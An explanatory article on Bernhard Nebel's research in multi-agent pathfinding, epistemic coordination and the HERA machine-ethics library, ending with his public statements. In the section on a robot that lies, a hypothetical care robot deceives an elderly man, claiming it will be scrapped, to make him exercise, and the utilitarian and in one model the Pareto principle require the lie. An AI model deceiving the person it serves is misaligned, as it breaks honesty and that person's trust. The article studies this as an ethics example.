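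Nebel later worked with the researchers in Parma whose proof he had criticised. *Multi-agent pathfinding on strongly connected digraphs* (Ardizzoni, Consolini and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, gives a test for whether a task on such a network is solvable. The test runs in time proportional to the number of points. The paper also describes an algorithm, diSC, that finds a solution of length O(*kn*²*c*), where *k* is the number of agents, *n* the number of points and *c* the length of the longest corridor. Doubling the number of agents on the same network doubles this bound. The solution need not be the shortest, but industrial users often care more about getting a workable one in reasonable time.

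According to the University of Freiburg's publication list, Nebel, Pascal Bachor and Rolf-David Bergdoll also introduced a transport version of the problem in 2023. Its agents carry containers and can put them down at any time, which lets them complete some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. This version is NP-complete too.

### Agents who don't know where the others are going

In the work described so far, one program plans for all the agents. Nebel also studied agents that each make their own plans, cannot discuss them and do not know one another's destinations. These agents need epistemic planning, which considers what each agent knows or believes, including about the others.

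Thorsten Engesser, Thomas Bolander, Robert Mattmüller and Nebel developed a form of implicit coordination in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017). An agent's plan can include other agents' actions, but only if those agents will be able to see for themselves, when their turn comes, that the plan leads to the goal.

For example, S and C could start on a floor of four squares, two by two, with S at the top left and C at the top right. Both know that S is going to one of the right-hand squares and C to one of the left-hand squares, but each knows only its own exact destination. S moves down, and C moves left into the square that S has left. Both right-hand squares are now empty, so S can go to whichever it wants and announce that it has arrived. C can then do the same on the left. This works for all four combinations of destinations, and neither agent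 has to reveal its destination in advance.

Nebel, Bolander and colleagues (2019), in *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty*, investigated when such agents are sure to succeed. Even if everyone knows all the destinations, two agents may wait forever because each has a plan in which the other moves first. Agents can avoid this by being "eager", that is, by always preferring a plan in which they act themselves. But eager agents can keep undoing each other's moves, for instance if one wants everybody to go clockwise round a ring and the other anticlockwise. This cannot happen if they consider only shortest plans, because all their plans are then equally long and each move leaves everyone with one step fewer.

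That argument fails when destinations are unknown, because the agents no longer agree on how much work is left. In one of the paper's examples, agent 2 is three steps from its destination. It has to allow nine steps for agent 1, which may be going to the farthest of its possible destinations. With an announcement from each, that makes 14 actions. Agent 1 knows its own destination but has to assume the worst about agent 2, so it arrives at a different figure. A move that looks like progress to one may not look like progress to the other, and the two can keep moving forever without finishing, even if both always choose a plan that takes the fewest actions in the worst case.

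For example, suppose Anne can pull a lever to the left and Bill can pull it to the right. Either end position would achieve their shared goal, but Anne is sure only of the left one and Bill only of the right one. Anne sensibly pulls left and Bill right, but if they keep taking turns, the lever never reaches either end.

One remedy is for agents to include the moves already made in any new plan and never plan a return to an earlier situation. This guarantees success, but it can take extremely long. Twenty agents, each one step from its destination, could go through more than a million arrangements before they all arrive. Planning is also computationally hard, since deciding whether there is a plan within a given cost is PSPACE-complete when destinations are unknown. Nebel and colleagues concluded that communicating before setting off is worthwhile.

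### Passing a token

In the 2020 paper *Token-based Execution Semantics for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues, including Nebel, suggested a simpler remedy. Only the agent who holds a single token may act. Any agent can take the token at the start, and after that the holder decides who gets it next. If Anne takes it first, she pulls the lever all the way to the left and they are done.

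This always ends because the maximum number of actions left falls with every action and cannot drop below zero. If the holder's best plan needs at most ten more actions, it needs at most nine after the next one. This is true even if that action is handing over the token, because the new holder can either continue with the same plan or choose a better one. Handing over the token has to count as an action, since otherwise agents could pass it around forever without the number falling.

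The token holder has to know who should act next. Suppose an agent has an object that one of two others wants, but doesn't know which one. Without a token, it could put the object on the table for the right agent to pick up, but with a token it has to choose between them and may choose wrongly. Letting several agents receive the token at once would solve this but could bring back the endless runs. Everyone also has to know who has the token, so the agents no longer coordinate entirely without signals.

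The proof also assumes that agents plan for every situation in advance, which is often impractical. If they make new plans along the way, they can get stuck again. For example, two agents on opposite sides of a building want to get a ball onto the roof, which neither can see. The left agent kicks it, can't tell whether it landed on the roof or on the other side, and passes the token in case the right agent has to kick it back up. If the ball is on the roof, the right agent sees only that it isn't on the right-hand side. It might still be on the left, so the right agent returns the token, and the two can pass it back and forth for ever. Engesser and colleagues prevent this by making it part of the goal that whoever holds the token at the end knows the original goal has been achieved, which rules out some plans that would have worked.

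For pathfinding with unknown destinations, they reported that the simple token is enough, but it does not help agents learn from what they see. If a robot steps aside when it could have gone straight to one of its possible destinations, a human watching would conclude that it is going somewhere else. In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel looked at how agents could draw such conclusions in this special case. The 2020 paper still described the general case as an open problem.

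Nebel continued to work on knowledge and belief after he retired. In 2023 he, Bolander, Vaishak Belle and Andreas Herzig introduced a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* on epistemic planning. In 2024 he, Moritz Graf and Engesser presented a program that computes exact sequential equilibria for finite games in which players have incomplete information. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy makes sense given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs fit the strategies. They believed it was the first such program to work for these games in general. Epistemic planning now has its own track at the International Planning Competition, and *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) is the track's official guideline.

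## What has he said and done about machine ethics, autonomous weapons and the future of AI?

Nebel's work on coordination deals with how agents try to reach their goals and leaves aside whether they should. From 2017 he also published on machine ethics, the study of how a machine can judge whether an action is morally permissible. He helped design a software library for such judgements and then extended them from single actions to whole plans. He has said far less in public about weapons, regulation or the future of AI.

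### Several principles instead of one

In 2017 Nebel, Felix Lindner from his research group and Martin Mose Bentzen of the Danish Technical University described their library HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*. They addressed the worry that a robot that only optimises might do considerable harm on the way to the best final result. Most other researchers in the field either marked particular actions as forbidden or had the robot maximise utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is. HERA contains several principles from moral philosophy, and a robot can apply each to the same situation.

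Lindner and colleagues gave three reasons for this. A plan that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people. When the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate, signal that it is unsure and ask a human. Designers can also use different moral views to give robots different personalities. The third reason is slightly at odds with the second, since a robot with only one moral view cannot detect a conflict between principles.

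### How HERA represents a choice

Before HERA can judge anything, somebody has to describe the situation in what its designers call a causal agency model. Their first example is the well-known trolley case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. The model has these parts:

- **Actions:** throw the switch, or refrain.
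- **Consequences:** the one person dies; the five people die. Each is either true or false.
- **Causal rules:** the one dies if the bystander throws the switch, and the five die if the bystander does not.
- **Utilities:** −1 if the one dies and +1 if not; −5 if the five die and +5 if not.
- **Intentions:** whoever throws the switch intends to do so and intends that the five survive.

The rules must not be circular. The program can then start with the chosen action and work out first the consequences that depend only on it, then those that depend on other consequences. It always reaches a single answer.

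HERA defines cause using a version of the "but-for" test based on the work of the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. One fact causes another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. To test this, the program sets the first fact to false, overriding the rule that normally determines it, and recalculates what follows.

### Three principles and a trolley

The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander has to throw it.

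The Pareto principle compares outcomes item by item and never adds them up. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, brings no bad consequence that the other lacks, and is better in at least one respect. The principle permits any option that no other option dominates. In the trolley case, each option leads to the death of someone who would have lived under the other, so neither dominates and the bystander may choose either.

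Utilitarian and Pareto verdicts depend only on consequences. The principle of double effect also considers intentions and means: roughly, one may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but may not use harm to bring the good about. HERA permits an action under this principle if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends nothing bad.
3. The agent intends something good.
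4. Nothing bad that the act causes is a means to something good.
5. The consequences that the act causes add up to more than zero.

Throwing the switch passes because the bystander does not want the one person to die and the death does not save anybody. If the program forces that person to survive, the five still survive, because the trolley has left their track.

The fifth condition is HERA's weak version of the traditional demand for a "proportionally grave" reason. An act that saved six people and killed five as a side effect would pass, because its total is 1. The designers are also inconsistent about refraining from action. They first say that double effect cannot be applied to it, because in their models refraining causes nothing directly, and then say that the principle permits it.

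They included both the utilitarian and the Pareto principle because, in a psychological study by Lindner, Bentzen and two other researchers, the two principles conflicted in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult.

### A robot that lies for someone's good

The second example is closer to what a robot might really do. A care robot looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. It falsely tells him that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. He believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy.

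The false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. Lying therefore scores 4 and honesty −5, so the utilitarian principle requires the lie. The Pareto principle permits both options, because lying leaves Mr. Smith deceived and honesty leaves him unhealthy. The principle of double effect forbids the lie because the false belief is the means to his good health, even though the robot does not intend the belief for its own sake and the good outweighs the bad. If the program removes that belief, Mr. Smith does not exercise and does not get healthy.

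Someone who thinks that lying is wrong in itself can attach the −1 to the act of lying instead of to the belief. Double effect still forbids the lie, now because the act is bad. But this change has an odd result that Lindner and colleagues do not discuss. They define the Pareto principle in terms of consequences alone, so it ignores the utility of acts. Lying now has no bad consequence and therefore dominates honesty, so the principle forbids honesty and the robot must lie.

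### Does the verdict depend on the model?

This suggests the general objection that whoever writes the model may already have decided the verdict. The third example is a good test of this objection. An overloaded boat with four people aboard is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live; otherwise all four drown.

In HERA's model, the big man dies whether the crew throws him overboard or the boat sinks. The Pareto principle therefore requires the crew to throw him, since doing so saves three others. The principle of double effect also permits throwing him. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like using a death as a means, but answer that the act does not cause his death, since he would have died anyway.

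A modeller could instead treat "drowns after being thrown overboard" and "goes down with the boat" as separate consequences. Throwing the man overboard would then have a bad consequence that refraining lacks, so it would no longer dominate, and the Pareto principle would permit the crew to refrain. The designers anticipated something like this and called it incorrect to split the deaths by cause, because the model has to represent that the man dies in both cases. That answer is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which facts matter, which the program cannot make.

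Under double effect, the verdict depends on how the modeller describes the man's death. If the modeller keeps the two deaths separate and writes that the boat stays afloat because the man drowns overboard, his death becomes a means, and the principle forbids throwing him. The designers' version is more accurate physically, since losing his weight saves the boat. But the same defence is available for many killings, because one can nearly always say that the killer needed the victim's body out of the way, or in the way, and that the death was incidental. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness.

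The problem is more serious than the designers' answer suggests. If the big man had the only place in a life raft, he would have survived the sinking, so throwing him overboard would plainly cause his death. By HERA's definitions, double effect would still permit it, because the crew does not intend the death, the loss of weight is what saves the others, and the total is 3 − 1 = 2. So the act's permissibility did not depend on his being doomed anyway. Many people who accept double effect would want it to forbid throwing him overboard in this case.

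| How the modeller describes the case | Pareto: may the crew refrain? | Double effect: may it throw him? |
|---|---|---|
| He dies either way, and losing his weight saves the boat (HERA's model) | No | Yes |
| The two ways of dying are separate consequences | Yes | Yes |
| As above, but his drowning overboard keeps the boat afloat | Yes | No |
| He would have survived the sinking | Yes | Yes |

Only the first row comes from Lindner and colleagues; the others follow from their definitions. The utilitarian principle requires throwing him in all four. HERA reliably computes what a principle implies for a given description and can show which condition an action fails, so people can at least see what they disagree about. It does not protect against a careless or self-serving description. Its designers acknowledged that having to build each model by hand is a limitation.

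### Learning what people value

They took a step towards reducing that work by letting the robot be uncertain about utilities. It assigns a probability to each of several models and updates the probabilities when it observes people praising or condemning something.

Their example is a deliberately absurd problem from Stuart Armstrong, "Cake or Death". A robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and it does not know whether either is good. It starts by giving each of the four possibilities a probability of 25%. A cake is worth +1 or −1, and the three deaths +3 or −3. The robot assumes that people have an 80% chance of praising a good thing and a 20% chance of praising a bad one, with the figures reversed for condemnation. It then sees someone praise a cake and, later, someone condemn a killing. The table shows the robot's degree of belief that each principle permits each action.

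| Principle and action | At first | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: bake | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Utilitarian: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Double effect: bake | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Double effect: kill | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pareto: bake | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Pareto: kill | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A utilitarian robot learns nothing useful from the praise, because if the deaths are good they outweigh any cake, and if they are bad even a bad cake is the lesser evil. Lindner and colleagues derived a testable prediction from this argument, that people who reason as utilitarians will find the first observation less informative than others do.

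The Pareto principle performs worst. It ignores how bad each outcome is, so if cakes and deaths are both bad, neither option dominates, and the principle permits killing three people to avoid baking a cake.

The remaining 20% in the other rows reflects one observation and a robot that started neutral on killing, so giving it much weight would be unfair. Two more condemnations would reduce it to about 1.5%. The more serious limitation is that the robot learns what people praise, and people sometimes praise bad things.

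### IMMANUEL

The designers put HERA into a robot called IMMANUEL, built on InMoov, an open humanoid design. The name stands for "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes" and presumably also refers to Immanuel Kant. HERA checks a model against a principle and records which conditions the action meets or fails. The robot then picks a stored sentence pattern and matching movements. Asked about Mr. Smith, for example, it can explain that double effect rules out the lie because lying would use a bad means.

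The movements are meant to give the impression that the robot is thinking about the problem. Its designers wanted to use it to study how people reason about morality, and they reported from experiments that talking to it helped some people become aware of their own moral standpoint. This claim does not depend on the robot's verdicts being right. The designers also noted that people may expect different decisions from robots than from humans. If so, theories written for humans may be the wrong ones to install in robots.

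The models also did not represent the people affected. HERA could record that an action caused a harm and a benefit, but not that both fell on the same person. It therefore could not express a rule that allows hurting someone only if that person also benefits, as when a dentist hurts a patient to treat a tooth.

### From actions to plans

HERA judges one action at a time, but a planner produces sequences of actions. Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Nebel extended the approach to plans at a workshop in 2018, at the AAAI conference in 2019 and in *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2020). According to the University of Freiburg's publication list, they showed how to generalise judgements of single actions to whole plans and studied how much computation this takes. They argued that planning research had mostly focused on finding a workable plan or the best one, and that a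 system whose decisions matter to people should also take account of the ethical consequences of its plans.

The steps of a plan also have to be judged together. Unlocking a medicine cabinet may be harmless, and so may letting a child into the room, but doing one after the other is not.

The principles also differ in how hard they are to extend. If a rule only requires every act to be good or neutral in itself, the program can check each step in one pass through the plan.

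Checking a plan against the utilitarian principle is much harder, at least in the principle's obvious extension, which permits a plan only if no other plan leads to a better result. Suppose that reaching some goal is worth +1, nothing else has any value, and the plan being judged is to do nothing. Doing nothing is permissible exactly when no sequence of actions reaches the goal. A program that always gives the correct verdict can therefore also tell whether any planning task has a solution. That problem is PSPACE-complete, so judging a plan by this principle can be as hard as planning itself.

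The principle of double effect depends on what caused a harm, which can be hard to determine in a plan. For example, a robot closes two valves, either of which would cut off the water to a greenhouse, and the plants die. They would still have died if the robot had skipped either step, so neither step counts as a cause under the but-for test, although the plan obviously killed the plants. One remedy is to test what would have happened without various combinations of steps, but a plan with 20 steps has over a million combinations. A program can avoid checking them all in easy cases, but because there can be so many, moving from single actions to plans takes more than repeating the but-for test.

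### Public statements

In 2015 the journal *Künstliche Intelligenz* published *To Make the World a Better Place*, a four-page interview with Nebel by Marco Ragni (Ragni, 2015). Apart from that interview, no public statement by Nebel on autonomous weapons, human-level AI, the risks of AI or its regulation is easy to find. The closest are in his joint papers, where he and his co-authors expressed concern in 2017 about robots that only optimise and argued in 2020 that planners should take ethics into account. Both points are about how to design such systems.

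Wolfram Burgard, who is close to Nebel, has publicly opposed autonomous weapons. He became professor of autonomous intelligent systems at Freiburg in 1999. In 2018, he and 56 other AI researchers signed an open letter asking the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology to stop working with a defence company on such weapons. In the University of Freiburg's *Preventing Autonomous Combat Robots*, Burgard said that self-driving car technology could also be used in tanks, so researchers should draw a clear line between uses they support and uses they reject. He also said he would welcome a move towards an international ban, which the parties to the United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons were discussing that April.

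The AI section of the German Informatics Society (FBKI) followed in November 2021 with a statement in German, which its *Statements of the Chapter* page lists under the English title "AI experts and scientists against autonomous lethal weapon systems". Neither page mentions Nebel, so neither position can count as his. It is also unclear whether he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), which was open to AI and robotics researchers everywhere.
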